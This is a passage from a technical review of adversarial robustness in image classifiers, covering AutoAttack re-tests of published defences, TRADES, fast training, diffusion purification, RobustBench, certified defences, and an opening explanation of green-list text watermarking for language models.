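Of the re-tested models, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer to the same image. For all but one of these, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for 8. For the exception, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and the developers had used an attack that required much more computation, PGD with 180 restarts.

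A tax-reduction claim can survive a small drop in robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' plain adversarial training fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. A method that first trained the network on other images also scored lower than published, but its lead over plain adversarial training was 10.9 points, compared with 10.4 in the published results.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on six randomised models from three papers, testing three of the models at two perturbation limits. For these models, Auto-PGD averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the papers in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven of them and by more than 25 points in three. The largest fall was from 47.6% to 9.9%. For six tests, Croce and Hein had to estimate the published figure from results at other limits, so those falls are approximate.

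Croce and Hein could re-test only defences whose models were public or whose developers would share models or code, and several developers did not reply, so the sample was not random. If teams with weaker defences were less willing to share, the true proportion of overestimates was higher than the re-test found.

AutoAttack is still widely used. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is the standard tool behind RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Some researchers shorten it, which makes their results harder to compare with others. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits the FAB attack, runs 40 steps instead of 100 and tests a quarter of the images, on the grounds that FAB posed no threat to its models and that longer attacks add little. For CIFAR-10 that leaves 2,500 images, so a robust accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of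 about 2 points from sampling alone.

### The models with the smallest apparent accuracy cost

Croce and Hein's figures also allow a comparison that they did not make. They tested 25 CIFAR-10 models, letting the attack change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. An ordinary classifier reaches about 95% accuracy on unaltered images, so the models with the highest clean accuracy seemed to have the smallest safety tax. Nine of the 25 exceeded 89%. The table lists these nine, with plain adversarial training for comparison.

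| Method | Clean accuracy | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 15.5% | 0.3% | 15.2 |
| Replacement for the cross-entropy loss in training | 93.5% | 31.4% | 0.0% | 31.4 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, model A | 92.8% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 40.0 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, model B | 92.8% | 58.6% | 29.4% | 29.3 |
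| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.5% | 57.2% | 34.2% | 23.0 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 68.7% | 36.5% | 32.3 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 36.6% | 24.0 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 3.0 |
| Restricted hidden space | 89.2% | 32.3% | 0.3% | 32.0 |
| *Plain adversarial training* | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 3.0 |

Eight of the nine models lost more than 15 points, and the average loss across all nine was 25.6 points. Only one of the other sixteen lost more than 10 points, and the average loss in that group was 3.6.

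Five of the eight models had appeared to beat plain adversarial training on both clean accuracy and robustness. Model A's published figures, for example, were 5.7 points higher on unaltered images and 19.9 points higher under attack. Under AutoAttack, all five were less robust than plain adversarial training, by 7 to 17 points. They kept their higher clean accuracy and some robustness, so they offered a different balance between the two instead of the published gain in both. The other three had lower published robustness than plain adversarial training, and AutoAttack reduced it to almost zero.

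The exception was a method by Yair Carmon and colleagues, who used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 extra images and added them to adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 15.5 points higher than that of plain adversarial training, both in the published figures and under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) tested the extra images separately from other changes. On the same network design, the images raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 50.8% to 58.4% and its clean accuracy from 84.9% to 90.9%. The method therefore did reduce the loss of accuracy, though it required more data, and training took about two hours instead of one and a half.

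Nobody fixed the 89% cut-off before seeing the results, so it may exaggerate the pattern. Other cut-offs give the following counts:

| Cut-off for clean accuracy | Above it: models that fell by more than 10 points | At or below it: models that fell by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 8 of 18 | 1 of 7 |
| 87% | 8 of 14 | 1 of 11 |
| 89% | 8 of 9 | 1 of 16 |
| 90% | 6 of 6 | 3 of 19 |
| 92% | 4 of 4 | 5 of 21 |

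At every cut-off, large falls are more common among the models above it than among those below, and the difference is largest at 89%. No model has a clean accuracy between 87.8% and 89.2%, so any cut-off in that range gives the same result.

The 25 models are not fully independent cases. Four of the nine come from three papers that share an author, H. Zhang. Counting those four as one case leaves six, of which five fell by more than 15 points. Another paper supplied one model to the group trained with adversarial training and one to the group trained without it. The pattern is still strong enough to serve as a warning, and it has a simple explanation. A model that has gained little robustness would not be expected to lose much accuracy, so a failed defence can easily look like one that adds robustness with little loss of accuracy.

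### TRADES and the early-stopped baseline

For the method TRADES, the baseline mattered more than the attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced it as a way to balance clean and robust accuracy. Its training loss has two parts:

error on the unaltered image + β × the largest shift in the model's predictions that a permitted change can cause

A larger β puts more weight on robustness and less on clean accuracy. In the published figures, TRADES had 9.4 points higher robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' model. Under AutoAttack, TRADES kept almost all of that lead, at 9.0 points, although its clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower.

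TRADES's lead over plain adversarial training depended on when training stopped. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* reports that the TRADES result came from a copy of the network saved early, when it was most robust. When the researchers continued TRADES training to the end, its error rate on attacked images rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. For plain adversarial training, the error rate rose from 43.2% to 51.4%. Using the same attack as the TRADES developers and what they describe as the same network design, the researchers measured an error rate of 42.3% for plain adversarial training stopped early, compared with the published 43.4% for TRADES.

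They had picked the best copy using the test images, which can make a result look better than it is. But when they repeated the selection on a smaller network using 1,000 images held out from training, the error rate was 46.9% instead of 46.7%, so early stopping works without access to the test set.

Under AutoAttack, TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.08% and the early-stopped plain model has 53.42%. The comparison is not quite even. The plain model's network is twice as wide, and Gowal and colleagues found that plain adversarial training gained about 2 points when they moved from a smaller network to one of this size. The attack on TRADES was also limited to slightly smaller changes, 0.031 of the brightness range instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314), which helped TRADES a little. A difference of 0.34 points is too small to show which method is better, but it rules out a 9-point advantage for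 TRADES over a well-run baseline.

Gowal and colleagues then compared the two on identical networks, with early stopping for both:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.9% | 50.8% |
| TRADES | 82.7% | 51.9% |

They concluded that TRADES outperforms plain adversarial training, contrary to the earlier finding. But it was only 1.1 points more robust, and its clean accuracy was 2.1 points lower. The comparison also slightly favours TRADES, because its figures come from the better of two training runs, while those for plain adversarial training are averages over ten. The robustness gain shrank, and it is doubtful whether any reduction in the tax remains.

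TRADES can also produce false robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained it repeatedly on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, changing only the random starting values. One normal run had an accuracy of 53.6% on clean images, 24.4% under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. An unstable run had higher accuracy on clean images (55.9%) and under PGD (28.7%), but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack fooled the unstable model far more often than PGD did, which is a standard sign of gradient masking.

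The risk depended heavily on the settings. With 256 images per batch and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at β = 1, seven at β = 3 and none at β = 6. A developer using TRADES would lower β to try to reduce the loss of accuracy, so the settings meant to preserve accuracy were also the most likely to give misleading results.

### Free and fast adversarial training

Other researchers tried to reduce the amount of computation adversarial training requires. Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient computation both to alter the images and to update the network. It repeats this several times on each batch and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate.

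In *Fast is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revisited the single-step attack, which researchers had dismissed as too weak for training. They found that it worked if each attack started from a random point within the limit. They also used two general methods to speed up training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and arithmetic with fewer digits. The table shows their comparison on CIFAR-10.

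| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 4,966 minutes |
| Free training | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 minutes |
| Single-step training with the speed-ups | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| PGD training with the speed-ups | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

The single-step method is about 400 times faster than the original PGD training, but most of that difference comes from changes other than the single-step attack. With the same speed-ups and a different network design, PGD training took 69 minutes and produced a model 4.6 points more robust than the single-step version. Single-step training took 6.3 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy and PGD training took 17.5, so the fairer estimate is that single-step training is about 3 times faster.

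Most of the robustness remained under AutoAttack. With single-step training, robust accuracy fell from 46.1% to 43.2%, close to the original PGD model's 44.0%. With free training, it fell further, from 46.2% to 41.5%.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, later trained more than twenty methods, all with the same network design and training schedule on a given dataset. The choice of baseline again affected whether a fast method looked better or worse than standard PGD training. All the fast methods used weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training. PGD training had a robust accuracy of 44.3% under AutoAttack without averaging and 50.5% with it. FGSM-PGI, a fast method, reached 49.9%, which is 5.6 points above PGD training without averaging but 0.6 points below PGD training with it.

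FGSM-PGI still took 62% less time than PGD training with averaging, but its clean accuracy was 2.6 points lower. Its robustness was also within a point of that baseline's on two harder datasets, though on one of them it needed four times as much memory. Pan helped develop some of the other fast methods, so FGSM-PGI, which came from another team, is better evidence that the time saving is real. NuAT matched PGD training on CIFAR-10 with 50.1% robust accuracy, but on the harder CIFAR-100 its robust accuracy was only 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD training.

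### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack but loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this from the gradual decline that early stopping prevents. Wong and colleagues triggered catastrophic overfitting by leaving out the random start or by making the attack step too large. Accuracy under PGD was 0%, while clean accuracy was 85.2% and 86.1%, higher than the 83.8% of the version that worked. Anyone who tested these networks only with the training attack would have concluded that they were robust and had lost less clean accuracy.

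Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Measured with three small steps of PGD, robust accuracy instead rose to 86%. The single-step attack used in training had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on ordinary images.

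Even 50 steps of PGD can miss such a failure. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the method ELLE averaged 47.2% on CIFAR-10 under that attack but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points across three runs. A spread that wide suggests at least one run lost nearly all its robustness.

Pan's remedy is to check robustness on held-out images and reset the network to the running average of its weights when robustness drops sharply. With it, four CIFAR-10 runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with weight averaging. All the evidence comes from the method's developer, so the claim has not been independently tested.

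## What lasted in image robustness and what it cost, 2021 to 2026

AutoAttack gave researchers a common test, and in 2021 Francesco Croce and colleagues built a public ranking around it called RobustBench. It lists image classifiers with their accuracy on ordinary images and under AutoAttack. Its main CIFAR-10 list has 98 defended classifiers and one undefended one. The undefended classifier scores 94.8% on ordinary images and 0% when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels.

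Before RobustBench's ranking, a team that claimed a gain chose its own attack and often its own baseline. Now readers can compare any two entries under the same attack. RobustBench also distributes trained models, so outsiders can attack them without rebuilding them. But it excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation for each image, because a standard attack can't measure their robustness reliably (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*).

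A fixed test can also overrate a defence that happens to block it. The maintainers of RobustBench therefore accept stronger attacks from outsiders and rank each classifier by the lowest robust accuracy on record. For 94 of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries, this figure is within half a point of the AutoAttack result. For the other four, which all add an unusual component to the network, it is 2 to 11 points lower. The two figures are identical for most entries, but this may only mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack on them.

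### More data and larger networks

The largest lasting gains came from adversarial training with more images and bigger networks. The first four rows of this table show results for one network design, WideResNet-70-16, and the last shows results for a larger version.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Extra real images | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
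| 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million images from better generators | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 300 million generated images, larger network | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Training recipes also changed between the rows, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the images. Network size matters too. With the same 100 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 58.5% on a small network to 63.4% on a medium one and 66.1% on WideResNet-70-16, and clean accuracy rose slightly.

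Mądry and colleagues' original model has 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy. The best entry scores 6.6 points higher on clean images and almost 30 points higher under attack. These gains held, but some of the burden shifted to training. The 2024 model used 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's own training set.

### MixedNUTS and MeanSparse

MixedNUTS lowers the tax differently, by combining the outputs of an accurate classifier and a robust one. On CIFAR-10 it has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy, compared with 93.3% and about 71% for the two comparable robust networks on the list, each trained with 50 million generated images. On the harder CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy, compared with 75.2% and 42.7% for a single robust network. Giving up about one point of robustness for eight points of clean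 accuracy is worthwhile for many uses, though the user has to run two networks. The lowest robust figures come from the developers' own adaptive attack, so the gain has held up under AutoAttack, but outsiders have not yet tested it with an adaptive attack.

MeanSparse did not keep its gain. It takes a network that is already robust and suppresses small variations of its internal signals around their averages. This barely changes clean accuracy, and under AutoAttack it seemed to add one to two points of robustness. An attack with a smooth substitute for the new component, the technique that broke many of the 2018 defences, removed the gain on all three MeanSparse networks in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists:

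| Robust accuracy | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

A claim of one or two points is small enough for a modest weakness in the attack to account for all of it.

### Defences that adjust to each image

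An adaptive test-time defence runs an optimisation for each new image, either to clean the image or to adjust the classifier. Croce and colleagues re-tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10. Each one wraps an existing classifier, so the natural baseline is that classifier alone, which applies the same fixed computation to every image.

| What the defence changes | Reported robust accuracy | Re-test | Classifier without the defence | Running time |
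|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features, with a differential-equation layer (SODEF) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Image, by a hand-designed rule with random noise | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Image, by a hand-designed rule without noise | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Image, by a learned rule | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Image, with the help of other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
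| Image, by a self-supervised rule | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Image, in a single learned step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Image, with a generative model (ADP) | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Internal features, layer by layer (limit of 2 levels, not 8) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

Five of the defences were meant to improve classifiers that were already robust, but none did, and four made them less robust. The other four defences started from classifiers with little or no robustness. Of these, only ADP gained substantial robustness, but it still fell well short of plain adversarial training and took 176 times as long as the classifier alone.

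SODEF's developers used a strong attack but still got a misleading result. They ran AutoAttack on the original classifier and tested SODEF on the resulting images. But AutoAttack returns the unaltered image whenever it fails, and it fails often on a robust classifier, so most of the test images were unaltered. It also stops once the classifier is wrong, without making the error any more confident. Croce and colleagues altered every image as strongly as the perturbation limit allowed, which lowered accuracy on the transferred images from 60.9% to 52.2%.

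In two later evaluations, SODEF was also less robust than the network it was built on. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) measured 49.3% robust accuracy for SODEF and 53.7% for its base classifier. RobustBench lists a version built on a stronger network at 64.2%, and that network alone at 66.6%.

### Diffusion models as filters

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise a little at a time, seemed to offer a better filter. The best-known version, DiffPure, appeared in 2022. It first mixes the input with random noise:

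noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a starts at 1 and falls as more noise is added. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and its developers hoped this would also remove the attacker's changes. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the details that identify the object. The method is attractive because the classifier needs no retraining and the filter isn't specific to one type of attack.

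DiffPure's developers reported 71.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, ahead of the 66.6% that the best adversarially trained network then on RobustBench had. The figure fell as later teams computed the gradient more accurately. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, compared five attacks:

| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smooth substitute for the whole filter | 81.4% |
| Original evaluation | 71.3% |
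| Attack from a 2023 paper on diffusion classifiers | 53.5% |
| Lee and Kim's method | 51.1% |
| Full gradient, 200 steps, 20 random draws per step | 45.8% |

Doubling the steps or the draws made no further difference. The result was measured on 512 images, so the sampling margin is about 4 points, far smaller than the overall fall.

The difficulty was that a full gradient has to pass back through dozens of denoising steps, and storing them all takes more memory than most teams had. DiffPure's developers saved memory by solving an equation numerically, but errors in the solution weakened their attack. Lee and Kim avoided this by removing the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Li and colleagues kept the full process and used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing intermediate results.

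The usual shortcut of treating the filter as if it returned its input unchanged also failed. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the shortcut gives a poor gradient because a diffusion filter makes structured changes even to a clean image, whereas blurring and compression barely alter one. Replacing the shortcut cut robust accuracy for another diffusion filter, GDMP, from 75.6% to 24.1%. Lee and Kim also re-tested ADP and found robust accuracy of 33.5%, almost exactly Croce and colleagues' figure.

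DiffPure's robust accuracy is 45.8%, lower than the 53.4% of adversarial training with early stopping, though its clean accuracy of about 90% is 5 points higher. The best networks trained on generated images beat it on both measures. Its claimed lead over adversarial training therefore did not hold under this threat model. Diffusion models did help lower the safety tax by supplying training images.

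The remaining protection comes largely from randomness. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers that the filter would use. A version of the filter that adds noise only at the start lost almost all its robustness when the attacker knew that noise. Another version, which also adds noise while it cleans the image, kept much of its robustness until the attacker knew both sets of random numbers. Few real attackers would know them, so this test doesn't refute a claim made under the usual threat model, but it undermines the explanation that the filter works by removing the attack from the image.

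A defence that relies on chance is weaker if an attacker can try again. Suppose an altered image gets past the defence one time in five, and each attempt is independent. A test with one attempt per image would show 80% robust accuracy, but the defence would withstand ten attempts only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, both criticise single-attempt tests for this reason. Kassis and colleagues conclude that purification collapses once an evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submission. Limiting repeated attempts would reduce this risk.

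New diffusion filters keep appearing. Li and colleagues report that ADBM, which trains the diffusion model to remove attacks, is on average 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure at similar clean accuracy. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) combine several noise levels and report better robustness under four kinds of adaptive evaluation. They also show that an attack that mishandles the filter's internal optimisation can greatly inflate measured robustness. Both evaluations were more careful than DiffPure's original one, but outsiders have not tested either gain.

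### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and the faulty re-test

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to avoid nearly the whole tax. *Ensemble everything everywhere* describes a classifier that takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions as input and uses predictions from several of its internal layers. The classifier needed no adversarial training and ran the network only once per image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported more than 90% clean accuracy and 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

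A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is 0. Each class's final score is its third-highest score across the layers, so an attacker who has fooled only one or two layers should be unable to determine the answer.

The developers also pointed to what happened when they altered a plain grey image until the classifier labelled it as a particular object. The result looked somewhat like that object to a person, whereas on an ordinary network such changes look like noise. Earlier robust classifiers had shown the same property, so the resemblance seemed to be a sign of real robustness and usable gradients.

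Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code. They measured 88.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.8% under AutoAttack, consistent with the results in the developers' code repository. The higher figures in the paper came from larger models that were not public. The replication therefore succeeded, and the problem appeared only when the attack changed:

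| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax, which masked the gradient, with a simple average while searching for an altered image, then trying that image on the real defence. All of these techniques were already known. An existing check could also have exposed the weak evaluation. For this check, Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every image had a nearby altered version with a different label. The original attack passed only 60% of the time.

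The first version of their re-test was wrong. It ran the attack in stages, and each stage measured the limit of 8 brightness levels from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After k stages, a pixel value could therefore differ from the original by up to 8k levels. Fort (2025) found the error and, in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports changes of up to 160 levels, twenty times the limit. Fort also says the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" against attacks that stay within the limit.

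Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack, thanked Fort and added the results of Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had been testing the defence separately. The figures in the table come from the corrected version and are based on 100 images, so the final CIFAR-10 result has a sampling margin of about 6 points, which is too small for the original claim to hold. Fort is right that some robustness remains, since an ordinary classifier would have none. But Mądry and colleagues' model keeps 44.0% accuracy under attack, with clean accuracy less than 2 points below the defence's, so the defence does not have the advantage claimed for it.

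The mistake favoured the attackers, just as weak attacks favour a defence's developers. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program that is given only the original images and the original defence. The case also shows the value of public attack code, which let the person with the strongest motive to find the error look for it.

### How much accuracy robust models still give up

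RobustBench compares robust models with one another, so it provides little evidence of how much clean accuracy they lose relative to undefended models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with undefended ones, using published accuracies. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points. In the second row, the limit on the attack applies to the overall size of its change to the image instead of to the change in each pixel value.

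| Test | Models | Against the best undefended model | Against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per pixel value | 98 | −12.0 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, limit on overall change | 20 | −7.7 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 38 | −29.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 (30 models) |

The last column comes closer to measuring the safety tax, because it shows how much accuracy a particular network loses when its developers make it robust. The comparison with the best undefended model shows how much accuracy someone gives up by choosing a robust model over the most accurate one available. Part of that difference may come from newer designs and larger training sets that robustness researchers did not use.

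The last column covers only exact matches. For 94 of the 184 models with a match, nobody had published an undefended accuracy for the same architecture, so Bunzel used a related one. WideResNet-70-16, for example, is paired with the much shallower WideResNet-40-8. Including these approximate matches has little effect on the average gap for CIFAR-10 but raises it from 14.0 to 17.5 points for CIFAR-100.

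Averages over all models include old and weak ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best undefended model. Bunzel chose the ten by their AutoAttack results, which overstate MeanSparse's robustness, but this has little effect on the gap because MeanSparse hardly changes clean accuracy.

The safety tax on one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, fell by over 40% between 2019 and 2023 while robustness rose. An undefended version has 96.0% accuracy in VanillaBench. Yair Carmon and colleagues' 2019 model, trained with extra unlabelled images, is 6.3 points less accurate than the undefended version and has 59.5% robust accuracy. A 2023 model trained with 20 million generated images is only 3.6 points less accurate than the undefended version and has 67.3% robust accuracy.

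The exact size of the tax still depends on the baseline. Using RobustBench's own undefended WideResNet-28-10, which scores 94.8% rather than 96.0%, would reduce the 2023 gap from 3.6 points to 2.3. Neither comparison shows how accurate the undefended network would be if trained on the same generated images. On ImageNet, Bunzel used accuracies from the original training recipes even where an improved recipe existed, so those gaps may be too small. One robust ImageNet model appears 0.4 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart, which an outdated baseline could easily explain.

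### Whether the cost is inherent

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, however good the training. Their proof uses an invented classification problem. One strong feature agrees with the correct label, say, 95% of the time, and many other features are each weakly correlated with the label. A classifier that averages enough weak features can be almost perfectly accurate, but an attacker can reverse the average by shifting each of them slightly. A classifier that uses only the strong feature remains 95% accurate under the same attack.

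More generally, they proved that if a classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs is at most δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and an error rate of 1%, robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. More data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the problem itself.

The proof does not establish whether photographs resemble this problem. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied that, in common image datasets, pictures of different classes differ by much more than the permitted changes. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those pictures must therefore exist, and the remaining difficulty is finding one that also works on new pictures. Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2022) instead attributed the trade-off to the standard definition of robustness, which requires the same output everywhere within the limit, even where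 the correct probabilities would change slightly. They proposed a definition without this conflict.

Pang and colleagues' results on RobustBench give their remedy limited support. On WideResNet-28-10 with a million generated images, their method reaches 88.6% clean and 61.0% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 60.7% for an earlier method. On the larger WideResNet-70-16, its clean accuracy is half a point higher, but its robust accuracy is almost a point lower.

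Adding images raised clean and robust accuracy together by so much that a good part of the early tax must have come from too little data or poor training. This makes it harder to argue that most of the observed accuracy loss is inherent, but it doesn't show that the rest will disappear. The same WideResNet-28-10 design still loses about 8 points on CIFAR-100, and a theorem about an invented problem can't establish how much of that loss is necessary.

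### What a proof of robustness guarantees

Certified defences come with a proof, or certificate, that no change to a given image within a stated limit alters the classifier's answer. This guarantee does not depend on testing the defence against attacks.

Interval bound propagation follows ranges of values through the network. If a pixel value of 48 may change by up to 8, it lies between 40 and 56. A toy classifier that computes 3 × pixel − 100 and answers "dog" for any positive score then gives a score between 20 and 68, so the change cannot alter the answer. The method overestimates the range when values depend on each other. Subtracting the pixel from itself always gives 0, but treating the two ranges separately gives a range of −16 to 16. Such errors build up over many layers, so developers have to train the network to keep the ranges narrow.

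Provably robust models can be much less accurate on clean images. The one provably robust model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, from 2020, has 44.7% clean accuracy and a proven robust accuracy of 32.2%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, so a stronger attack could lower that by at most 0.4 points. But its clean accuracy is 54.8 points below that of the best undefended model, the largest difference in VanillaBench. The network has only five layers, which explains some of the difference. RobustBench also concentrates on unproven defences, so this model may not represent the best certified ones.

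Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. It classifies many noisy copies of the image, often around a thousand, and returns the most common answer. Andrew Cullen and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), give the guaranteed radius as

r = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(A) − Φ⁻¹(B))

where σ is the strength of the noise, A is a cautious low estimate of the leading answer's share, B is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, A = 0.9 and B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. This limits the overall size of the change. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows about 1.5 brightness levels each, far less than the 8 levels of the usual test. The guarantee is also statistical, since the shares come from a sample.

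Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer will stay the same under small changes to the image, not that it is correct. If an attacker has already altered the image, the classifier may certify the wrong answer. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be certified every time. The usual guarantees also don't cover rotations and other changes that are poorly measured by a limit on pixel differences, and an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search.

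Average robustness can also hide the images that are easiest to attack. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave false labels to 1% of the training images, chosen because they seemed easy to move across a class boundary. After adversarial training, a standard attack succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images. Among the mislabelled images whose false label the network had learned, a permitted change to the image switched the prediction to the true label 91.1% of the time. The test shows how far the weakest cases can fall below the average, but it creates those cases deliberately, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary images fail.

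## Watermarks that claimed to cost no quality, 2023 to 2026

Making an image classifier robust usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary images by some amount. Several teams have claimed that watermarks, the hidden signals that let a detector recognise generated text, images or audio, can be added without any comparable loss of quality.

Papers on watermarks make three separate claims, and evidence for one provides little information about the others. Unchanged quality means users get output as good as they would without the watermark. Resistance to removal means nobody can erase the watermark without spoiling the content. Resistance to forgery means outsiders can't make the detector accept content the model never produced.

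### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed changing the scores just before the draw. With a secret key, the method works like this:

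1. A hash function turns the key and the previous token into a number that looks random.
2. That number splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The program adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token, and the model draws as usual.

The lists change with the previous token, so no word is always in favour. The detector does not need the language model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists, counts the green tokens and computes

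z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. An unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, so the top line is the surplus. The bottom line is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation.

In one example from the paper, a marked text has 36 tokens and γ is 0.25. Chance alone would give 9 green tokens, but the text has 28. The standard deviation is √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 2.6, so z is 19 / 2.6, or about 7.3. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as marked if z is above 4, which by their formula should happen with about 3 in 100,000 human texts. Very short answers can't be identified as marked, because with γ at 0.5, even a text made only of green tokens needs 16 of them to reach a z of 4.

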